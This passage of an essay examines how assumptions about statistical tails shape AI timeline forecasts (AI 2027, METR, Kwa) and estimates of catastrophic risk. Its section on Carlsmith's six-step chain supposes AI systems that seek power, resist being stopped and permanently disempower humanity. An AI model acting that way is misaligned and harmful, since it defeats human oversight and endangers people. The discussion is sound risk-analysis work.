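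The simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic used log-normal distributions for the required horizon, the current doubling time, the extra time to make the AI fast and cheap, and the lead of internal models over public ones. They fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes. For the growth curve, Lifland assigned 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowing curve.

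Lifland's interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years of human work, with a median of 10 years. If the distribution is log-normal, its mean is about 10,700 years. This absurd mean has little effect on the forecast, because the waiting time depends on the number of doublings. The table shows how long it takes to reach several horizons, starting from 15 minutes with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and excluding any speed-up from AI doing research.

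| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (median) | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,200 years (90th percentile) | 8.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 million years (1-in-1,000 level, log-normal) | 12 years | 3.6 years |
| 10^14 years (1-in-1,000 level, Student t with 3 degrees of freedom) | 22 years | 3.7 years |

The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, so no requirement can delay the date beyond that. Lifland wrote of wanting "an even fatter right tail than a lognormal" for the required horizon, but expected growth to be superexponential by then anyway, in which case the fatter tail matters little, as the last column shows. If growth is exponential, the fatter tail adds a decade to the most extreme dates. The choice between the two growth curves changes even the median wait by a factor of two.

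The second method, which Lifland preferred, adds up the months needed to cross a series of gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. For six of these gaps, the time needed has a log-normal distribution. Lifland's medians for the six total 24.5 months, but the means total 68, because each distribution has a long upper tail. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave a median of 18.3 months for the feedback gap, with an interval from 1.7 to 58. A log-normal with that interval has a median of 9.9 months, so no log-normal fits all three of their numbers.

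Lifland and Jurkovic gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, on the grounds that if one capability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. This makes early dates more likely, because it raises the chance that all six gaps turn out shorter than their medians from 1.6% under independence to about 22%.

The simulation makes a second normality assumption in how it correlates the gaps, because it draws their percentiles from a multivariate normal distribution. If one gap exceeds its one-in-100 level, a second gap does so 27% of the time. That probability falls to 10% at the one-in-10,000 level and approaches zero at more extreme levels. With a multivariate Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the probability levels off near 45%. The normal distribution therefore understates the chance of very late dates if one missing breakthrough could make several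 gaps extremely long at once.

### What the critique changed

The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, criticized the growth curves and largely set aside the log-normal sampling. Because the 45-month limit holds wherever the superexponential curve starts, the curve would predict a superhuman coder within four years even if today's AI could only do tasks that take a nanosecond. A reader who changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035.

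titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's data, while endorsing none of them. The table shows when each reaches the horizon that Jurkovic thought sufficient (1.5 months) and the one that Lifland did (10 years).

| Growth curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
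| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The first two curves are already wrong, since the leading models' 50% horizon in late 2026 is about a working week. The other four give central forecasts ranging from next year to never, a wider range than any choice of tail for the inputs could produce.

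Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a superhuman coder by 2027 remained a serious possibility. They agreed that the particular superexponential formula was fairly arbitrary, though they found it more plausible than titotal's alternative. They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first said the critique would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

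Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, in response to another critic. The revision moved the median 18 months later under the first method and 15 months later under the second. Allowing for diminishing returns to research accounted for 13 of those months under the first method and 8 under the second. Two of the other changes added uncertainty by replacing fixed numbers with distributions, and they had little effect on the median. Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten added one month under each method, and uncertainty about software's share of progress added three months under the first and two under the second. The ends of the forecast moved further than the median. The upper limit of the first method's 80% interval went from 2039 to 2052.

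Lifland and Jurkovic also later disclosed a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, their code could multiply the rate of progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the median by about nine months, several times as much as either of the added distributions did.

### The later models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both methods with a single model in December 2025. With Lifland's central estimates, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about two years of that shift to a smaller estimated effect from AI-assisted research, and about a year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised parameter estimates.

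The forecast date still depends mostly on the assumed growth curve. Kokotajlo calculated that a purely exponential horizon trend would delay the arrival of an "automated coder" (an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) by five years to 2034, or give 2030 if the doubling time were a faster four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that the parameter controlling whether doublings get easier can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

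Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. It draws its basic inputs independently from triangular distributions, which rise and fall in straight lines between two limits and so have no tails. Kwa finds that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. If each triangle peaks in the middle of its range, the chance of drawing both a value from the slowest 10% for automation and one from the worst 4% for diminishing returns is 0.4%. If the two always moved together, the chance would be 4%. Drawing the inputs independently therefore makes late dates look less likely in this model, as do the limits.

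The model also contains a logistic curve whose tail does affect the forecast. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and it forecasts when that share will pass 99%. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, close to METR's starting estimate, and automation doesn't speed up that growth. With a mid-range slope, the share takes 5.1 years to go from 50% to 99% under the logistic curve. With the same slope at 50%, it takes 4.1 years under a normal curve and 7.4 years under a Student t curve with three degrees of freedom.

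Kwa defends the logistic curve by arguing that, once AI does most of the work, each further unit of capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. If the last few tasks are unusually hard, a curve with a heavier tail fits better. The AI Futures Project's model avoids an endless tail by setting the logistic's ceiling at 105% instead of 100%, so that AI eventually automates everything. But a ceiling of 101% would put full automation about 50% farther from the curve's midpoint, and there are no data to choose between the two ceilings.

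Forecasts moved the other way in 2026, toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the required horizon from three years to one, but at a constant four-month doubling time this brings the date forward by only about six months.

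A further update in mid-2026 added two other ways to set the date, one extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolating how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed would mark an automated coder. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers were working at only 1.04 times their unaided speed, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching a 20-fold speed would take 44 months.

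The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that all three approaches gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to all three approaches, which also share a model of how compute and research grow. The forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

They also adjust the tails by hand, evidently because they do not trust the ones their simulations produce. In December 2025, the model gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2062, and Lifland moved that date to 2085. In the 2026 update, a third forecaster thought the model was overconfident and cut its nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035 to 80%, which roughly doubles the chance of a later date.

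### Even steps or rare jumps?

All these models describe smooth progress at an uncertain speed. An older dispute is about whether progress is smooth at all. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it comes mostly from many small innovations, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a few insights to matter far more than the rest. They disagree partly about the tail of the distribution of innovation sizes.

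Suppose powerful AI requires 100 units of progress, and one innovation arrives each month, worth one unit on average. If the innovations' sizes follow an exponential distribution, the chance of finishing within 50 months is about one in 100 million. If they follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and the same mean, the chance is roughly one in 40, nearly always because of a single enormous innovation. The typical arrival date is also somewhat later under the power law, because usually no such innovation occurs and progress is slower than average.

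The research group AI Impacts searched nearly 40 historical trends in technology for sudden jumps. By 2020 it had found ten events that each advanced at least one trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. For example, the first nuclear weapons did this for explosive energy per kilogram. Such jumps are rare, but they count against any model that makes them practically impossible.

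However, the survey can't be used to estimate a tail index. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so the share of trends with a jump is closer to an upper limit than an average. The survey also measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, which makes a modest improvement look huge if the trend had been almost flat. And a jump in one measure may have little effect on anything else.

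Kokotajlo has considered modeling a yearly chance that a new research paradigm changes the slope of the horizon trend. The simulation could then include sudden changes, but someone would still have to decide how large they could be.

### Which dates can a forecast support?

For a given growth model, the middle of a forecast hardly depends on the shape of the tail. In the opening example, the chance of arrival within five years is 33% under the log-normal and 31% under the Student t, and within 15 years it is 72% and 74%. But the chance of arrival within one year is 2.7% under the log-normal and 4.6% under the Student t. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an emergency next year should therefore not rely on a probability that comes only from a fitted curve.

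The two distributions give similar average waiting times only if long waits are capped. Without a cap, the mean is 14.4 years under the log-normal and infinite under the Student t, although a simulation that stops in some final year will produce a finite mean that depends on that year. If any wait longer than 50 years counts as 50, the means are 12.7 and 12.6 years. A government planning for the next half-century can use the capped mean with little loss of relevant information.

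The probability that powerful AI arrives late depends on the growth model as well as on the tail of the distribution. The AI Futures Project attributes the long right tail of its forecast partly to slower growth in compute and staff in later years, which spreads the remaining uncertainty over more time. In the opening example, replacing the log-normal with the Student t adds about two percentage points to the chance of waiting more than a century, while giving 10% probability to a lasting plateau in progress, like the one in titotal's last curve, adds about ten.

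## Do estimates of catastrophic risk depend on thin tails?

Even if we knew when powerful AI would arrive, we would still need to estimate separately how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and how much harm a catastrophe would do. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, and thin-tailed assumptions affect it mainly through how forecasters combine uncertain numbers. The amount of harm can vary over a far wider range. If its tail index is near or below 1, the average harm depends largely on the worst possible outcome, to which past events are a poor guide.

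### A chain of six probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. It gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (65%).
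2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is what "existential catastrophe" means here (95%).

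The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith says people using this method may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so may treat the steps as less related than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the answer. For example, a forecaster who never goes above 90% can give a chain of six steps at most 53%, and a chain of ten at most 35%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

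### What changed when the probabilities became distributions

A single number for each step hides how unsure the forecaster is. The best-known attempt to correct this kind of problem is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which addresses the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations among so many stars. The paper gives a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

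They also recombined published estimates at random, taking each factor from a different estimate. The resulting number of detectable civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of the combinations gave a number below 1.

In 2022 a health economist applied the same method to a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed advanced AI would be invented, using a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. In the table, the "geometric mean of the odds" is calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1−p), taking the geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability.

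| Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds at each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean at each step, then multiplied | 9.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the simulated risks | 9.7% |
| Median of the simulated risks | Just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the simulated risks | 1.6% |

The essay presented this as a fall from 18.7% to 1.6% after accounting for uncertainty. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more.

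However, the estimate fell from 18.7% to 9.7% because the answers at each step were averaged differently, and then to 1.6% because the results were averaged differently. Replacing numbers with distributions did not lower the mean. When quantities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so the second and third rows agree.

The simulation also mixed different people's answers. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% at all six steps and another gives 20%. Their overall risks are 53% and 0.006%, with a mean of 27%. If a simulation draws each step from either forecaster at random, the mean falls to 2.8%, because it usually combines answers from both. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the mean risk from about 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%.

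Conditional probabilities account for events that tend to happen together, but they do not remove this problem, because errors of judgement in estimating them can also occur together. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to align an AI system with its developers' intentions may also underestimate how hard it is to stop one that has gone wrong.

### Which average should guide a decision?

The Fermi calculation works because it estimates the chance of an empty galaxy rather than the expected number of civilisations. In the toy example, the expected number is 100 with or without uncertainty, but uncertainty makes an empty galaxy more likely because billions of stars share the same unknown rate. If that rate is equally likely to produce 200 civilisations or none, the average is still 100, but the galaxy has a 50% chance of being empty.

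The question is whether a single event happens. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the same as if the risk were known to be 10%. Someone deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk should therefore use the ordinary mean rather than the 1.6% figure. On the survey's figures, that mean is between 9.7% and 17.3%, depending on how answers at different steps are related.

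The spread still matters for deciding what to investigate. Suppose a precaution removes all risk but is as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risk is known to be 10%, society should take the precaution, and further research into the size of the risk is useless. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 46%, which also averages 10%. Research that reveals the true figure would let society take the precaution only if the risk is 46%, and the expected loss would fall from the equivalent of a 5% chance of catastrophe to 1.8%. The health economist drew a similar conclusion, recommending research into whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to gain power, because answers to that question best distinguished high-risk from low-risk results.

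### Pooling forecasts that disagree

A similar choice arises when several experts give an overall probability. Suppose five of them put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15%. A popular alternative, averaging the log-odds (equivalently, taking the geometric mean of the odds), gives 4%.

Averaging log-odds implicitly assumes normality. If each expert reports the true log-odds plus independent normal noise, the best-fitting value is the average of their reports. If the noise has heavier tails, the best-fitting value depends less on outliers, as in the scaling-law fits, and for Laplace noise it is the median. The table shows what happens if the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million.

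| Assumption about the experts | Pooled value, lowest forecast 0.1% | Pooled value, lowest forecast one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise in log-odds | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Laplace noise in log-odds | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Student t noise, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1.5 | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| One expert is right, but nobody knows which | 15.2% | 15.2% |

Under normal noise, one expert who is very confident that the risk is low can reduce the pooled risk by a factor of four. The pooled risk is higher under a Student t distribution, which treats that expert's extreme forecast as a likely mistake and gives it less influence.

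*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the log-odds method altogether, partly because it can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and each of three experts assigns 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third.

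A commenter on the essay suggested that averaging log-odds would be correct if the noise were normal. The essay's writer replied that even then the result is not the probability to bet on, because the true log-odds remain uncertain and converting them to a probability is nonlinear. For the five forecasts above, the standard error of the average log-odds is 1.2. If all values of the true log-odds were equally plausible beforehand, the probability to bet on would be about 7%, not 4%. With many independent forecasters, this gap disappears and the average of the log-odds approaches the truth, while the average of the probabilities does not.

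Evidence from ordinary forecasting favours methods that combine forecasts using log-odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested one such method on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it outperformed several common alternatives. The method also moves the pooled forecast further from 50%, on the theory that each expert is too cautious because they have only part of the evidence. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, averaging log-odds gave a log loss of 0.370, against 0.392 for averaging probabilities (lower is better), but moving the result further from 50% raised the loss to 0.386.

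It is doubtful whether these results apply to AI catastrophe. Forecasters of elections and treaties get regular feedback, but nobody can measure forecasters' typical error on a catastrophe that has never happened. Adjusting for excessive caution is especially risky here, since doubling the pooled log-odds in the five-expert example would reduce the estimated risk from 4% to 0.2%.

The disagreement may not resemble independent noise either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. If two camps hold incompatible views of how AI will develop, and one view is roughly right, the mean of their probabilities is the better summary. The five forecasts pool to between 4% and 15%, whichever rule is used. Uncertainty about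 the size of the harm can change an estimate far more than the choice of rule does.

### When the worst case sets the average

Suppose the number of deaths in a class of disasters follows a power law starting at 10,000, and no disaster can kill more than a fixed maximum.

| Tail index | Median deaths | Mean if the maximum is 800 million | Mean if the maximum is 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
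| 1.0 | 20,000 | 123,000 | 146,000 |
| 0.6 | 32,000 | 2.3 million | 5.7 million |

At a tail index of 1.5, the maximum makes no practical difference. At 0.6, the mean would be infinite without a maximum, and raising the maximum tenfold multiplies the mean by 2.5. The median barely changes from row to row, so someone who has seen only typical disasters can't tell which row applies.

Historical averages are also misleading at an index of 0.6. If a disaster can kill at most 8 billion people, about 90% of the mean comes from disasters that kill more than 100 million, and only one disaster in 250 is that large. A record of 100 disasters has a 67% chance of containing none that large, in which case its average is typically no more than about 580,000 deaths, a tenth of the true mean.

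Real catastrophes can have tails this heavy. In a 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, Aaron Clauset estimated a tail index of about 0.5 for battle deaths. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb also found indices below 1 for deaths in armed conflicts over the past 2,000 years and in 72 major epidemics. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated an index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per cyber incident. But in 2016, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, described the size of data breaches well. Both cyber studies counted records rather than money, and the cost of a lost record varies.

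Cirillo and Taleb account for the limit that no war can kill more people than exist. They rescale death tolls so that those far below the world population hardly change, while those approaching it go to infinity. They then fit a power law to the rescaled tolls and convert back to the original scale, which gives a finite mean. For large conflicts, this mean is well above the average of the recorded death tolls. They conclude that the historical average understates the danger, and that a few peaceful decades are little evidence that war has become less deadly.

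This argument has weaknesses when applied to particular risks. Many ancient death tolls are guesses, although Cirillo and Taleb found that their results held even with substantial errors in these figures. Cirillo and Taleb also scaled old death tolls up in proportion to population, which assumes that a war that killed a twentieth of humanity then would kill the same share now. There is no comparable record for AI. Data on wars and epidemics show that a very heavy tail is plausible when harm spreads from person to person or state to state, but they don't give the tail index for harm caused by AI.

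### Is a tail in rated severity a tail in harm?

The closest thing to severity data for language models comes from *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions. AI judges scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Three human experts also rated a sample of 519 answers, and their ratings ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judges' scores did.

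Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula from the study of earthquakes,

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors rated m or higher. If b is 1, each extra point on the scale makes errors ten times rarer, and a smaller b means that a larger share of errors is severe. With the AI judges' ratings, b ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25. Two models that made errors equally often could therefore differ greatly in how often those errors were serious.

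Converting these ratings to a tail in harm requires a further assumption. If each extra point makes an error k times as harmful, the formula implies that harm follows a power law with a tail index of b/log₁₀ k. With b at 0.6, the index is 0.6 if k is 10 and 2 if k is 2. Seismologists can make this conversion because they know that each unit of magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy. Nobody has measured k for language model errors, and it surely varies with use, since a fabricated court ruling does more harm in a legal filing than in a trivia game.

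Ratings that stop at 4 can't establish a heavy tail in the usual sense either. Wang accepts this and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that, within the scale, higher ratings become rarer more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution. Seventeen of the 21 models met that definition, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them.

The slope also depends on where the fit begins. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the fit to the AI judges' ratings used all 5,548 errors, while for Ministral-14B it used only the 231 rated 2.5 or higher, so the paper's main example of two equally accurate models compares different parts of the scale. Other pairs of models still differed when Wang used the same starting point for all of them, but the reported link between model size and severity reversed. When each model had its own starting point, the correlation between size and b was −0.56, which suggested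 that larger models had heavier tails. When every fit began at 1.5, the correlation was +0.84.

Wang also tested whether minor failures predict major ones, by fitting the formula to errors on easy questions and using it to predict how many errors on hard questions would score 3 or more. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes for easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. A developer who extrapolates from mild conditions to harsh ones can therefore underestimate severe failures even if the assumed shape of the tail is correct.

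### Does a heavy tail justify unlimited spending?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a heavy tail can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis. His example was climate change, but the argument applies to any catastrophe that could leave people extremely poor. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), so it matters more to people who have less. The value of guaranteeing one small extra unit for the future is then the average of C^(−η).

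If ln C is normal with a known mean μ and variance σ², this average is e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite. But if the analyst has to estimate the variance from limited data, ln C follows a Student t distribution and the average is infinite, like the mean waiting time under a Student t curve in the previous section. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

In the table, η is 2, and ln C has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.87. The minimum is the lowest level consumption can fall to.

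| Minimum consumption | Value of a guaranteed extra unit, normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 4.5 | 24 |
| 0.01% of today's | 4.5 | 21,000 |
| None | 4.5 | Infinite |

The choice of minimum determines the answer under the Student t but is irrelevant under the normal curve. Weitzman knew this, and suggested basing the minimum on how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death.

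William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently heavy and the value of additional consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death every day, so they evidently do not treat the worst outcome as infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck argued in the same year that once the loss is bounded, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one, because it may give more probability to outcomes that are bad but not extreme.

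Another reply is that an infinite value for the first unit does not imply unlimited spending. If society guarantees the future an extra 1% of today's consumption in every outcome, total consumption can't fall below that 1%, and the value of the next unit is finite. Such a guarantee may be impossible in a catastrophe that kills everyone, but the loss from extinction is then a single large amount rather than an unbounded tail. Its size depends on how much weight future generations should have, which is a moral question. Once someone has chosen a finite figure, the expected loss is that figure multiplied by the probability of extinction, so the argument again depends on estimates like Carlsmith's.

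### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that a very small calculated probability is often smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and M is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | M) · P(M) + P(X | not M) · P(not M).

Suppose a developer calculates that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is, the total risk is 11 in a million. Improving the calculation until it gives one in a billion lowers the total only to 10 in a million. Finding out whether the argument is flawed would change the estimate much more.

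The same reasoning applies to an assumed tail. Under a normal curve, a loss of ten standard deviations or more has a probability of about one in 10^23. If the analyst allows a 1% chance that the true distribution is a Student t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability rises to about one in 480,000. Almost all of that probability comes from the Student t. An analyst whose conclusion depends on a thin tail this far out must therefore be nearly certain that the tail is thin.

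Larger estimates are less fragile. If there is a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound, and the risk in that case is anywhere from zero to 50%, the total risk is between 4.5% and 9.5%. The method's weak point is P(X | not M), the risk if the argument is unsound, because it has to be estimated without using that argument. An analyst can make almost any project look dangerous by choosing a high value, so the choice needs separate justification, such as the record of similar technologies.

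### Do published risk estimates include a severity distribution?

Official definitions of catastrophic AI risk usually set a threshold for harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither gives probabilities for harms of different sizes above its threshold.

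The omission matters if the tail is heavy. Suppose an incident counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, with the death toll capped at 8 billion. If the tail index is 1.5, the median is about 80 deaths and the mean is 150. If it is 0.6, the median is about 160 and the mean is about 240,000. Two companies could report the same probability of crossing the 50-death threshold even though their expected death tolls differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

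Carlsmith's chain contains a crude severity distribution. The first four steps give a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage, and the first five give a 5.4% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. If disempowerment counts as a loss of $500 trillion, roughly the world's private wealth, a power law through these two points has a tail index of about 0.15, far below any of the estimates for wars or epidemics. The index is so low because of the mechanism he describes. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system seeking power would resist attempts to stop it, so a disaster that reaches $1 trillion may be much more likely to continue than the history of other disasters suggests. Someone who doubts that mechanism should reject the 40% probability at the fifth step, and could replace it with an estimate from a curve fitted to past disasters.

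In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) observes that little empirical evidence supports estimates of AI catastrophe and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that do not rely on a single probability. A developer could state a range of probabilities for each of several levels of harm, such as 50, 50,000 and 50 million deaths. Readers could then see how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows, and whether the developer's conclusion depends on the part of the tail for which there is no evidence.
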